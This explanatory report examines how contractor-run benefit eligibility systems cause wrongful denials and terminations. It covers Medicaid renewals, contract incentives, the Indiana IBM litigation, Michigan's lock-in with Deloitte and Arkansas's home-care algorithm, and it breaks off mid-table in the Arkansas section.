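# How automated benefit eligibility systems fail when governments outsource them to contractors

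## What an outsourced eligibility system is and who does what

An eligibility system is software that applies a benefit programme's rules to a person's records and decides or recommends whether that person qualifies and for how much. Governments use these systems for health coverage, home care, unemployment pay and cash welfare. Many outsource the work to contractors, which are companies that build, run, maintain or check any part of a system. One firm can hold a large share of this business. Pradhan and Liss (2024) reported in *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors* that 25 US states had awarded eligibility contracts to the consultancy Deloitte.

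A wrongful termination ends a benefit for someone who still qualifies, and a wrongful denial rejects an application from someone who qualifies. Caseworkers have always made both errors, but a caseworker who misreads a rule harms the people on one caseload, while the same mistake in software affects everyone the rule applies to. In the United States and Australia, thousands of people have lost benefits or been wrongly accused because of such software errors, which lasted for months or years.

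Much of the American record concerns Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, including children, pregnant women and many older or disabled people. The federal government and the states share the cost, and each state runs its own programme under federal rules. State participation is voluntary, but every state takes part, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee noted in *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a class action over that state's programme, TennCare. About 65.6 million people had Medicaid in August 2026, according to federal figures cited in *August 2026 CMS report* (Gaba, 2026). To qualify, a person must fit at least one eligibility category and meet its income limit; Tennessee has dozens of categories. For most children, parents and pregnant women, the income test uses a tax-based measure called modified adjusted gross income (MAGI).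 Categories based on age, blindness or disability have their own income rules, and some also limit savings.

### From application to renewal

Dana Reyes and her family are an invented household in a state where Medicaid covers low-income adults generally. Dana earned $3,000 a month packing orders in a warehouse from January to August, when the seasonal work ended, and she has earned nothing since. She lives with her nine-year-old son, Leo, and her mother, Ruth, a disabled 58-year-old widow who already has Medicaid. In September Dana applies for herself and Leo.

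The applicant fills in one online form that covers Medicaid, the related children's programme (CHIP) and subsidised private insurance. She enters names, an address, family relationships and income, and uploads a payslip. Small errors can arise at this stage. One Tennessee mother found that the state's portal put a dollar sign in front of her son's weekly working hours, so 14 hours looked like a wage of $14.

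The software then compares Dana's answers with records held elsewhere, such as wage files, Social Security data and other programmes' case files. *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026), a survey of state officials, found that in 25 states the same system also handles food aid and cash welfare. Two accurate records may not match if they cover different periods. Dana's tax record for the year will show $24,000. Income averaging spreads a yearly figure like this evenly over shorter periods and treats the result as what the person earned in each. It would treat Dana as earning $2,000 every month, including the four months in which she earned nothing. If she had drawn unemployment pay in those months, an agency using this method would conclude that she had hidden $8,000 in earnings.

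The system next applies business rules, each of which is one condition of law or policy written as an instruction that software can apply. For example, if the applicant is a child and the household's monthly income is below a set limit, then the applicant qualifies in the children's category. Tennessee's system combines a long series of these rules into an algorithm. Dana qualifies as a low-income adult on her current income, and Leo qualifies as a child.

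A caseworker may confirm the result, or the software may issue a binding decision without a caseworker's review, which is called auto-adjudication. Its appeal is speed. States settled 66% of MAGI applications within a week in April 2026, according to *April 2026* (2026), a statistical snapshot from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. Only 7% took longer than the 45 days that regulations allow. Brooks and colleagues counted 15 states that use artificial intelligence to support eligibility and enrolment work, including five that use it to read figures off uploaded documents. An AI agent would do more. It is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools, for example to search records or update a case.

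Dana then receives a notice of decision, a letter with the agency's decision, the reasons for it, and instructions for appealing. Software usually writes this too. In Tennessee, if-then statements select paragraphs for a template, so a letter can misstate the reasons even when the decision is right. If Dana disagrees, she can appeal and present her case to a hearing officer.

Approval lasts until the next redetermination, the periodic check of whether someone already receiving a benefit still qualifies. For most people in Medicaid this happens once a year. From January 2027 most adults in Dana's category will face it every six months. The steps stay the same, as the agency told state directors in CMS's *Implementation of “Eligibility Redeterminations”* (2026):

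1. The state tries to renew coverage from data it already holds, without contacting the person.
2. If the data do not settle the matter, the state sends a form with the known details filled in and allows at least 30 days for a reply.
3. Before ending coverage, it considers every other category in which the person might qualify.
4. If none fits, it gives at least 10 days' notice and offers a hearing.

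The third step protects people like Ruth. She once received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), federal cash aid for poor people who are old or disabled, but lost it when a Social Security widow's benefit raised her income. Her income is now over the limit on a plain income test, but she still qualifies through a special category for disabled widows and widowers, which doesn't count that benefit. A system that checks only her income will wrongly end her coverage. *Federal Requirements and State Options Enrollment and Renewal Procedures* (2017), from MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, lists the search through other categories among the duties of every state.

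Most people who lose coverage at renewal lose it without being found to earn too much. CMS reported that states dropped 20% of the 5.8 million people due for renewal in April 2026. States dropped 15% of everyone due for procedural reasons, usually because a form or document did not arrive in time, and found only 5% ineligible based on a form. People dropped for procedural reasons may still qualify, and the share dropped this way ranged from under 1% to 46% across states. In 44 states, the software automatically closes a case if it has no renewal information by the due date or shortly after. This can happen even when a form has arrived but no one has processed it, so 38 states now flag returned paperwork from every channel, according to Brooks and colleagues.

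### Who controls what

Dana deals with one website and one phone number. Behind them stand up to eight parties:

- The legislature decides who qualifies and for how much. It also sets the timetable: Congress passed the six-month renewal rule in July 2025, which gave states 18 months to rework their systems.
- The funding government attaches conditions to its money. In Medicaid, that means federal rules and technical guidance for programmes that states run.
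- The administering agency is legally responsible for the decisions. Its officials turn statute into detailed policy, approve the design and choose the launch date. When they want the software altered they issue a change request, a formal order to the contractor that often carries its own price and waits in its own queue.
- The system builder writes the business rules into code. It usually also handles data conversion, the moving of people's records from an old system into a new one, and often stays on for years to maintain what it built.
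- The call-centre operator takes applications, renewals and appeals by phone. Tennessee's operator, Automated Health Systems, employs about 400 people there, none of whom can decide a case.
- An assessment firm measures need where a benefit depends on it. If Ruth applied for home care, its assessor would visit her and record what she can and cannot do, and those answers would feed a formula.
- An independent verifier tests the system or reviews the project. Independent verification means checking by a party that did not build the system, often a second contractor. The verifier can warn but seldom has the power to stop a launch.
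- A debt collector pursues money that the agency believes someone owes, working from an amount that the agency supplies.

One party can own an eligibility system while others operate it or decide policy. In an interview that The Texas Tribune carried with the KFF Health News investigation, Kenneth Smith, who leads Deloitte's national human services division, argued that states own the technology and direct its operation: "They're not Deloitte systems." The findings in *A.M.C. v. Smith* partly support his claim. Deloitte designed, built and still maintains Tennessee's system, but a state official, Kimberly Hagan, had the final say over the design and still approves updates.

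Formal authority does not settle who caused a particular error, though. Statutes leave gaps that whoever writes the code has to fill, such as how long the software should wait for a reply or which record to use when two conflict. Officials and programmers often make these decisions together. Hagan stated in a legal declaration that TennCare and Deloitte had jointly designed the rules for converting old records. Contractor lock-in can also limit the control an agency gains from owning the software. Lock-in is a government's inability to replace a contractor at reasonable cost, because only that contractor can run or change the system. A locked-in agency owns the software and decides the policy, but it cannot correct a faulty rule until the contractor does the work.

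### The right to notice and a hearing

In the late 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare once a caseworker and a supervisor agreed that the family no longer qualified. The family received a letter with reasons and had seven days to request a review, which was conducted only on paper. They could get an in-person hearing only after the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional guarantee of due process requires the hearing to come before the payments end, because people who lose welfare by mistake may have nothing to live on while they wait.

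The majority required a hearing, but not a full trial. The agency must give timely and adequate notice that details its reasons. Recipients must be able to speak for themselves, present evidence and question the witnesses against them, with a lawyer if they can find one. The decision-maker must not have taken part in the original decision, must rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and should give reasons. The majority observed that the same constitutional limits apply when a state disqualifies someone from unemployment pay.

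The justices disagreed about the cost. The majority accepted that states would pay some ineligible people while their hearings were pending and would probably never recover the money, but it judged that mistakenly cutting off someone's benefits was worse. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, objected to making a government pay money "that it does not owe, never has owed, and never could owe." Designers of eligibility systems face the same choice, because the software must either continue or stop payments while a doubtful case is unresolved.

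Medicaid regulations, in eCFR's *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries*, adopt the *Goldberg* standard and extend the right to a hearing to people whose applications the state denies or takes too long to decide. A notice must state the action and its date, the specific reasons, the specific regulation that supports them, how to get a hearing, and when coverage continues while a hearing is pending. The state must normally send the notice at least 10 days before the action, but may shorten this to five days if it has facts, verified if possible, that indicate probable fraud.

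Suppose the state writes to Ruth on 20 May that her coverage will end on 31 May. If she asks for a hearing before the 31st, the state must generally keep covering her until a decision. If she asks later, she may still get a hearing, since states can allow up to 90 days for a request, but her coverage may lapse in the meantime. Tennessee gives people 40 days to appeal, but they must appeal within 20 to keep their benefits during the appeal. If Ruth keeps her coverage and then loses, the state may try to recover what it spent on that coverage. The state can refuse a hearing if the only issue is a change in law that automatically affects a whole group.

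Before the hearing, Ruth may examine her case file and the records the state will use. The regulations do not mention the code that produced the decision. In 1970 the adverse witness was typically a caseworker, whom the recipient could question. When a business rule makes the decision, Ruth can contest the facts about her income, but she may have no way to learn that the software never checked whether she qualified under the widow's category. All of these rights depend on a letter. If it goes to an old address or gives a reason too vague to answer, the deadline can pass before she knows she has anything to contest.

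### The five main cases

Contractors did different jobs in the five programmes that supply most of the evidence. Deloitte built Tennessee's entire system, for instance, while the Australian government devised the debt calculation itself and hired private firms to collect the debts.

| Place | Programme | Years | Main contractors | What they did | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Medicaid, food aid and cash welfare | 2006–2009 | IBM, Affiliated Computer Services | Ran intake, call centres and document handling | Applicants and recipients in 59 of 92 counties; no reliable total of wrongful decisions |
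| Arkansas | Medicaid home care | 2016–2018 | Center for Information Management | Wrote software that turned assessments into hours of care | Thousands of older and disabled people whose hours the state recalculated |
| Tennessee | Medicaid (TennCare) | 2019–2024 | Deloitte, Automated Health Systems | Built and maintained the system; ran the call centre | Thousands, by the plaintiffs' account |
| Michigan | Unemployment pay (MiDAS) | 2013–2015 | FAST Enterprises, SAS Institute, CSG Government Solutions | Built the system; supplied fraud-detection software; helped manage the project | About 40,000 wrongly accused of fraud |
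| Australia | Income support (Robodebt) | 2015–2019 | Probe Group, Dun & Bradstreet | Collected debts that the government had calculated | More than 400,000 |

The figures in the last column measure different things. Michigan's is the number of false accusations, Australia's is the number of people with unlawful debts, and Arkansas's includes people whose hours rose or stayed the same.

If Ruth lost her coverage because a rule left out disabled widows, she would want to know who was responsible: the official who approved the rule, the programmer who wrote it or the verifier who let it pass. She might also ask how long the error lasted before anyone who could act on it noticed, and what then stopped them from correcting it. Those three questions apply to each of the five cases.

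## What the contract pays for and what it leaves out

The contract, settled before anyone writes code, sets out what work the company will do and which of its mistakes will cost it money. Someone like Ruth can lose her coverage through an error that carries no financial penalty for the company.

### What each form of payment rewards

Suppose Dana's state hires a company to build and run its eligibility system for a fixed price of $10 million. The company agrees to build what the specification describes and keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so it has good reason to finish quickly and no reason to add anything the specification omits. If nobody wrote down the rule for disabled widows, the company can finish the job without it, and the state must pay for a change request to add it.

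A company paid by the hour isn't under pressure to skimp. If the state wants another month of testing, the company will do it at $150 an hour. But it also earns $150 an hour for fixing its own mistakes, unless the contract requires it to fix them for free.

A company that runs the call centre might instead charge per transaction, at $30 for each application it processes. The company then earns the same $30 whether a worker spends an extra hour tracking down Dana's last payslip or sends her file on without it. If the state turns Dana down and she applies again, the company collects a second fee.

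States can also add bonuses for meeting targets and penalties for missing them, and the effect depends on which targets they choose. Another option is to give the company a share of any savings. If the company keeps a tenth of what the state saves and Ruth's coverage costs $12,000 a year, the company earns $1,200 when her coverage ends, whether or not she still qualified.

Speed targets are easy to write because the software already records when each application arrived and when the decision went out. Accuracy costs more to measure because someone has to reopen the file and decide it again. If a contract penalises only lateness, a wrongful denial can therefore cost the company less than a late decision. Suppose the company receives 10,000 applications in a month, earns $30 for each, and pays a $50 penalty for each one it finishes after 45 days. On day 45, 1,000 files still lack a document,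 and 700 of those applicants qualify. Finishing all 1,000 late would cost the company $50,000 in penalties, while denying them all that day would avoid the penalties and wrongly reject 700 people.

- If the company waits for the documents, it earns $300,000 and pays $50,000 in penalties, which leaves $250,000.
- If it recommends denying all 1,000, it earns $300,000 and pays no penalty. When 500 of those people apply again, it earns another $15,000, for a total of $315,000.

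The company earns $65,000 more by denying the applications, and the timeliness report shows a perfect month. A penalty of $100 for each wrongful denial would just outweigh that gain if the state found all 700. If the state checked only enough files to find one in five, the company would owe $14,000 and still earn more by denying. At that level of checking, the penalty would have to be about $500 to remove the incentive.

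### Indiana's contract with IBM

Indiana signed a contract with a gap of this kind in December 2006. Governor Mitch Daniels had called the state's programmes "America's worst welfare system". There were complaints about fraud and errors, and analysts had found that poor residents made more than two million unnecessary trips to welfare offices each year, according to the Court of Appeals of Indiana in *State v. Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp* (2014). The state decided to copy Texas by letting people apply online or by phone and processing their cases centrally. IBM, leading a coalition that included Affiliated Computer Services, won the ten-year, $1.3 billion contract.

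The state kept the final decision on each case. But about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, according to Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer's *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023).

The contract ran to more than 160 pages before attachments. Its performance measures appear in the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016). Eight general standards defined satisfactory work, and four sets of measures carried set sums of money:

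- Key performance indicators, which dealt with timeliness.
- Transition milestones, for moving the work to the new system on schedule.
- Federal penalties, for fines from Washington.
- Service levels, which measured how accurately IBM processed cases and set stricter error limits than the state had used before.

The service levels applied only from "Steady State", the stage after all 92 counties had switched, which the project never reached. The two sides agreed to apply some of the key performance indicators earlier, so IBM owed money for slow work during the rollout, but the accuracy measures had not yet taken effect. Accurate decisions were among the contract's policy objectives, but a clause prevented those objectives from expanding IBM's obligations.

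IBM switched 12 mostly rural counties to the new system in October 2007, another 27 in March 2008 and 20 more in May 2008. Trouble began in the first group. Previously, one caseworker guided a family through the whole application. Under the new system, workers took tasks from a computerised queue, and callers reached a different person each time. One missing document could cause a denial, and the denial letters didn't identify the mistake. Drawing on the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's account, Wu and Meyer describe a backlog of about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost documents by early 2009. They also report that call-centre workers sometimes recommended premature denials to make their work look timely. They don't give a count of those denials, but a penalty on lateness alone would encourage them.

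The state later collected individual stories for its lawsuit. In one, a woman missed a renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She phoned the call centre to explain but still lost her Medicaid and then her food aid.

State officials saw the early problems and expanded the project anyway. They also added to IBM's work 11 times, including for a new health plan that drew far more applicants than they had predicted. A recession more than doubled the unemployment rate, and floods in 2008 led both sides to pause the rollout. In October 2008 the official in charge of the welfare division still gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey. The rollout stopped for good in January 2009, with 59 counties on the new system.

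### How many people left the rolls

Because the rollout was partial, Wu and Meyer could measure its effect by comparing enrolment in the 59 converted counties with enrolment in counties that IBM never reached, before and after each switch. They linked state records covering nearly three million recipients to tax data. They left out the two most populous counties, Marion and Lake, because those were poor matches for the rest.

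The method is called difference-in-differences, and small invented numbers show why it matters here. Suppose 1,000 people receive food aid in each of two counties. A year later, after a recession has begun, the county without IBM has 1,100 recipients and the converted county has 950. The raw fall is 5%. But without the switch the converted county would probably have reached 1,100 too, so the loss is closer to 14%. In the study this takes the form of a regression:

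log(enrolment) = county effect + month effect + δ × converted + population factors + error

The county effect absorbs permanent differences between counties, and the month effect absorbs statewide events such as the recession. "Converted" equals one after IBM's system arrives and zero otherwise, so δ is roughly the proportional change that followed the switch. A second version estimates a separate δ for each quarter. The method assumes that the two groups of counties would otherwise have moved in parallel, as their food-aid enrolment had for 18 years.

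| Programme | One year after the switch | Average over three years | Six years after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food aid (SNAP) | −15% | −10.1% | −3%, not statistically significant |
| Cash welfare (TANF) | −24% | −19.0% | No remaining difference |
| Medicaid | −4% | −2.8% | −2% |

The Medicaid figures are the least certain. IBM converted whole regions at a time, so neighbouring counties may have shared other shocks. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the three-year falls in food aid and cash welfare stayed significant at the 10% level, but the fall in Medicaid did not.

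Renewals caused much of the fall in enrolment. Cash recipients had to renew every six months, and most people on Medicaid only once a year. Cash recipients might also have lost benefits more often because they were poorer and coped less well with paperwork, so Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been receiving all three benefits before the first switch. In that group, cash enrolment still fell by 11.5% and food-aid enrolment by 4.2%, while Medicaid enrolment barely changed. Adults like Dana will soon have to renew Medicaid every six months too.

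Some of the people who left the rolls may no longer have qualified, so not every departure was a wrongful termination, but ineligibility is unlikely to explain the whole fall in enrolment. People who dropped off food aid in IBM's counties had incomes 7.9% lower than people who dropped off elsewhere, and they were more often disabled. If the new process had mainly removed people whose incomes were too high, those who left should have been better off. The pattern reversed among applicants, where those who failed to get in tended to be less needy.

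### The cancellation and the lawsuit

In March 2009 the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including lost mail, misfiled documents and long waits. IBM replied that the contract had no measure for many of them, but it agreed to work on them. That summer, federal officials wrote to the state about people wrongly dropped from the rolls and denials without proper notice of appeal rights. They had learned of these problems from complaints by lawyers, advocates, legislators' offices and the public.

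By September the state had chosen a hybrid system that returned decisions to local offices and restored face-to-face help. It asked IBM to build this system, but the state and IBM could not agree on a price. The state cancelled the contract in October. By then IBM had received more than $437 million.

The two sides sued each other on the same day in May 2010. After a six-week trial, Judge David Dreyer ruled for IBM in 2012 and awarded it $52 million, or about $63 million with interest. He wrote that "neither party deserves to win this case" and blamed "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition" (Law360, 2012). He accepted that IBM had consistently missed timeliness targets, but reasoned that it had paid the penalties and that paying them was an alternative way to perform the contract.

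The Indiana Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in 2016. Under the contract, penalties compensated the state for certain losses but did not limit its right to cancel. The justices found no single decisive failure, but concluded that IBM's many breaches were together serious enough to justify cancellation. They did not accept the recession as an excuse. The contract was based on the assumption that there would be no serious downturn, and IBM could request changes if there was one, but it never did. IBM also never gave formal notice about the floods, and it had already received extra money for the surge in health-plan applications.

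IBM argued that the real fault was the state's decision to end face-to-face meetings. The court answered that a company that doubted the plan should not have signed. That settles who owed whom money, but Dreyer's verdict is a more convincing explanation of why people lost benefits: the state designed the remote system and extended it after a bad pilot, and IBM ran it poorly.

A second trial judge set the state's damages at $128 million, including $125 million for the extra costs of moving to the hybrid system. That amount equalled the contract's cap on direct losses, and the remaining $3 million equalled its cap on indirect ones. Subtracting what the state owed IBM for equipment, subcontracts and changes left a net award of $78,178,109. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld that award in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019).

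Justice Geoffrey Slaughter dissented on the damages. He argued that IBM had never agreed to build the hybrid, so the state had received a windfall and would have been worse off if IBM had fulfilled the contract. He predicted that future bidders would stay away or charge more to cover the risk. His warning also applies to accuracy penalties, which make careless work expensive, but companies will raise their prices to cover the risk, and some won't bid.

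### Contractor lock-in in Michigan

Indiana could cancel its contract partly because 33 counties still used the old process. A state that has moved everyone onto one system would find this much harder, because a new contractor would have to learn the code while the state kept providing benefits.

Michigan signed with Deloitte in 2006 to build Bridges, a system that handles Medicaid, food aid and other benefits. *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*, from KFF Health News, cites a 2010 audit by the state's auditor general. The audit found that agencies had not managed the project effectively or made sure that the state could run Bridges alone, because "the contractor did not transfer knowledge and skills" to state staff. The auditor linked this failure to a $50 million increase in the original contract, which started at roughly $70 million. Later additions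 brought the contract to $124.1 million.

The finding holds both sides responsible, because Deloitte had not passed on the skills and officials had not insisted that it do so. The salaries the state offered made those skills harder to recover. The trade blog Going Concern quoted a report, in *Deloitte Is Lending Michigan a Helping Hand*, that the state's technology department had lost 15 people to early retirement and had advertised several jobs at about $42,000 a year, but nobody applied. Deloitte received a one-year contract for about $15 million to maintain the system.

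Deloitte then used its familiarity with the system as a selling point, writing in a later bid that "Deloitte understands Bridges." Its contracts for Bridges since 2006 total roughly $768 million, and the latest runs to 2030. Michigan's health department maintains that it can now operate Bridges independently. If so, the state has chosen not to, but it could at least use that option to bargain with Deloitte.

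Bargaining also requires officials who keep track of the work. In 2026 Michigan's auditors reviewed the monitoring of 276 state technology contracts of all kinds, worth about $6.6 billion, and concluded that it "was not sufficient". Nearly a quarter of the contracts they sampled had no monitoring reports, WZMQ 19 reported in *Michigan lawmakers debate competing fixes after audit finds major gaps*.

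### The American market in 2026

The federal government pays 90% of what a state spends on designing and installing a Medicaid system and 75% of the cost of running one that CMS has certified. The usual rate for Medicaid administration is 50%. Congress created the higher rates in 1972 for claims processing, and regulators extended them to eligibility systems in 2011.

These rates weaken a state's incentive to bargain. If officials talk a $10 million upgrade down to $8 million, the federal government saves $1.8 million and the state saves $200,000. The rates also favour software over people, because a state pays 10 cents of each dollar spent on developing a system but 25 to 50 cents of each dollar spent on eligibility workers. They don't directly favour contractors, since the same rates apply to work by a state's own programmers.

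In fiscal 2025, states and the federal government spent $9.0 billion on Medicaid computer systems, including $2.8 billion on eligibility systems, according to MACPAC's *State Medicaid Enterprise Systems* (2026). Contractors received $7.4 billion, or 82% of the $9.0 billion. Tennessee spent $731.7 million, the most of any state in MACPAC's table, including $257.6 million on eligibility systems.

MACPAC warns that contractors' employees now hold much of the knowledge of these programmes. States often require bidders to have worked on Medicaid before, which limits the number of companies that can bid. This requirement benefits Deloitte, which has contracts in at least 25 states. Its Tennessee contract alone is worth $1.12 billion over a decade.

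In return for the higher rates, CMS reviews a state's plans, approves contracts of $5 million or more, checks a system's readiness before launch and certifies it after at least six months in use. CMS can reduce the funding if a system stops complying. States must also meet set outcomes. MACPAC's example, an eligibility decision within 90 days, again measures speed.

The 2025 federal budget law has brought these companies many new orders. By January 2027, 42 states and the District of Columbia must check that many adults on Medicaid work, volunteer or study for 80 hours a month, unless they are exempt. Every affected eligibility system needs new business rules and data sources. KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* cites documents with company estimates totaling at least $45.6 million for five states. Some of that covers food aid and other changes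 in the law.

In March 2025 the consultancy Accenture estimated that adding a work requirement then before Iowa's legislature to the state's system would cost up to $7 million. By July, after Congress had passed a federal work requirement, Accenture estimated that adding it and other Medicaid changes would cost about $20.3 million. Accenture attributed the increase to the extra changes in the federal law. That may be right, but Iowa had little means of checking because Accenture already ran the system and the state faced a fixed deadline. Illinois arranged to pay Deloitte a fixed fee of $2 million for the work requirement, which was only part of the state's work.

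CMS announced in January 2026 that contractors had promised discounts through 2028. Optum, which runs Vermont's system, had pledged a lower price on a separate work-requirement module, but the offer was of no use to the state because, a state official explained, using the module would mean moving to a new system.

### Do contractors profit when people lose coverage?

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden made that accusation in June 2025 against Maximus, which they described as the largest contractor for Medicaid eligibility determinations. Their letter, summarised in *As GOP Pushes Massive Medicaid Cuts to Pay for Tax Bill* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), relied partly on what Maximus had told investors. The company had said that changes requiring contact with the public "increase our activity volume", and that a smaller Medicaid programme need not mean less work if checks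 became more frequent.

Those remarks support a narrower charge than the senators made. They show that Maximus expects to earn more from extra checks, which cause people to lose coverage, as the renewals in Indiana did. They don't show that it earns a fee for each person removed. Governments gain more financially from coverage losses than contractors do. Wisconsin officials estimated that about 63,000 adults could lose Medicaid under the work requirement, which would save $532.6 million in a year. Deloitte estimated that the two software changes behind the requirement would cost just under $6 million.

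In October 2025, Senators Warren, Wyden, Sanders and Warnock wrote to Deloitte, Conduent, Gainwell Technologies and General Dynamics Information Technology to ask how states pay each company and what penalties it faces for wrongful terminations of coverage, according to *Warren, Wyden, Sanders, Warnock Probe Medicaid Contractors on Faulty Eligibility and Enrollment* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). In a brochure for Medicaid officials, Conduent promised that its services would cut costs and improve outcomes. Deloitte, responding to the broader criticism in statements to KFF Health News, repeated that the states are in charge and said it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities."

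Deloitte has a fair point that a contractor paid a fixed fee to build a new rule has no financial motive to remove people, since it earns the same whether the rule removes 10,000 people or none. But it also loses no money if 3,000 of those 10,000 still qualified, unless the contract sets a financial penalty for wrongful removals and someone checks for them.

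## Turning benefit rules into code in Arkansas home care

In January 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received each week and switched to an algorithm. By May about 4,000 people had lost hours. Software mistakes caused some of these cuts, but many others happened because the software correctly applied a rule that allowed less care.

The programme, ARChoices, is part of Medicaid and pays aides to help older and disabled people wash, dress, eat and get out of bed, so that they can stay out of nursing homes. It served about 8,800 people in 2018, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

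### From the nurse's judgement to the formula

Until 2013 a state nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of help the person needed. Disabled adults under 65 could get up to 56 hours a week. The state then introduced a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, but nurses still set the hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for recipients. From 2016 the nurses only asked the questions. An algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) produced the hours:

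1. The nurse scores the answers. For everyday activities the scale runs from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent).
2. The software takes about 60 of the answers and ignores the rest.
3. It sorts the person into one of 23 groups.
4. It looks up the weekly hours that the state has attached to that group.

The software sorts people using a method that *A RUG-III Case-Mix System for Home Care* (Bjorkgren, Fries and Shugarman, 2000) adapted from nursing homes. It checks seven clinical categories in order and stops at the first that fits. The first is for people who receive at least two hours of therapy a week. The second covers treatments such as a ventilator, and the third covers conditions such as multiple sclerosis. The fourth, "clinically complex", includes cerebral palsy and pneumonia. The fifth and sixth are for memory problems and behaviour problems, and everyone else goes into the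 seventh, "reduced physical functions". Within most categories, the software then divides people by a points total, from 4 to 15, for four activities: moving in bed, getting on and off the toilet, using the toilet, and eating.

Suppose Ruth has cerebral palsy and lives in Arkansas. Her diagnosis puts her in the clinically complex category. She gets four points for moving in bed, three for using the toilet, three for getting on and off it and one for eating. Her total of 11 puts her in the group for 11 to 15 points. A year later her condition is the same, but a different nurse sees her on a good day and records that she needs "limited" rather than "extensive" help to move in bed. That answer is worth three points instead of four, so her total falls to 10 and she drops into the group for 6 to 10. If the state gives 40 hours a week to the higher group and 24 to the lower one, she loses more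 than two hours of help a day.

The hours in the example above are invented, but real cuts were as large. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had received 56 hours of care a week for years. After her 2016 assessment she was due to get 32 hours a week, although her condition had not improved.

### What the designers had measured

The method came from interRAI, an international non-profit network of health researchers that licenses its tools to software companies. interRAI's *Resource Allocation* lists reimbursement, staffing and comparisons between populations among the method's uses. A group average works well for those purposes. An agency with 500 clients can manage if it is paid the average amount for each client, because some need less and others need more. Ruth has only her own hours, so an average that is too low for her leaves her without help she needs.

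Bjorkgren and colleagues tested the home-care version on 804 people in Michigan, who received about four hours of paid care a week and 30 hours of unpaid care, mostly from their families. The groups explained 33.7% of the variation in the combined cost of paid and unpaid care. For paid care alone they explained 26.3%, and only 7% without the therapy groups. Arkansas used the groups to set paid hours, but they predicted the cost of paid care less well than the combined cost. The low figure doesn't prove that the groups misjudged need, since paid care in Michigan also depended on how much a family could do. But it gave Arkansas little reason to think that a person's group showed how many paid hours they needed.

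The study also shows why a single point could matter so much. Clinically complex people with totals of 11 to 15 used 2.6 times as much care as the average client, while those with totals of 6 to 10 used 1.17 times as much. These averages came from only 15 people in the higher group and 31 in the lower.

Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid attorney who led the challenge to the system, complained that getting sicker could reduce a person's hours. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who helped design the method, denied this. The study's averages support De Liban's claim. People in the last category with totals of 9 or 10 used 1.41 times the average amount of care. If one of them caught pneumonia, they would move to the clinically complex group that averaged 1.17. Whether hours fell in Arkansas depended on the number the state had assigned to each group.

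### Where the errors arose

interRAI designed the method, the Center for Information Management turned it into software for Arkansas, and the state decided how many hours each group received. Problems arose each time work or information passed from one party to another.

The software's results depended on how assessors recorded what they saw. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because of the amputation.

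The Center for Information Management then used a version of the method that did not account for diabetes. Its president, Douglas Zimmer, said the company had believed it was doing the work correctly. New York used the same version, and diabetes is not among the conditions that Bjorkgren and colleagues list. Fries did not consider the omission an error, though he told the state that the other version suited Arkansas slightly better. The mistake was the failure to settle which version Arkansas had adopted.

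The company's failure to code cerebral palsy properly is harder to defend, because Bjorkgren and colleagues list it as a clinically complex condition. Zimmer accepted that this was the company's error.

The state made its own mistakes. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, it admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set each group's hours. Craig Cloud, who ran the responsible division, testified that he did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. Fries said he advises governments to phase in cuts or exempt existing recipients, and to let staff adjust the results, but that Arkansas officials did not listen.

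### How the errors came to light

Ethel Jacobs, an elderly ARChoices recipient, and Bradley Ledgerwood, a man with cerebral palsy, sued the department's director in federal court in May 2016. At the trial that October, Fries explained how the method worked. De Liban asked Fries whether he could sort a person's assessment himself. Fries worked through Jacobs's answers and reached a different result from the state's software. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation and that the department would restore Jacobs's hours.

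The calculation that left out diabetes was the wrong one. Fries later reported to the state that the omission had harmed about 19% of recipients, or roughly 1,600 people. The cerebral palsy error, which also emerged during the litigation, produced wrong results for hundreds of people and usually lowered their hours. The Markup (2020) reported that hundreds of people lost hours because of the two errors. The federal judgment doesn't say how many people either error affected, so the best estimates come from Fries's report and from journalists.

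Finding the fault was expensive. The court awarded $83,787 in costs and fees, covering 379 hours of legal work, according to the docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). By then Jacobs had died, and the award went to Legal Aid on behalf of her estate.

Ordinary appeals had not exposed the problem. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won. When officials discussed the cerebral palsy error by email, some suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object. De Liban replied that nobody could be expected to appeal over a software fault that the department had missed. One official eventually argued that the state should compensate the people affected.

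### Coding errors and policy choices

A coding error makes the software's result differ from the rule it is supposed to apply, but even flawless code will carry out a policy choice, because the choice is part of the rule. Someone can tell them apart by applying the rule by hand to the person's answers and comparing the result with the software's, as Fries did in court. As Ruth's case shows, the consequences can look similar to the person who loses care.

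| What changes | Ruth's points | Her group | Hours a week | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | Clinically complex, 11–15 | 40 | – |
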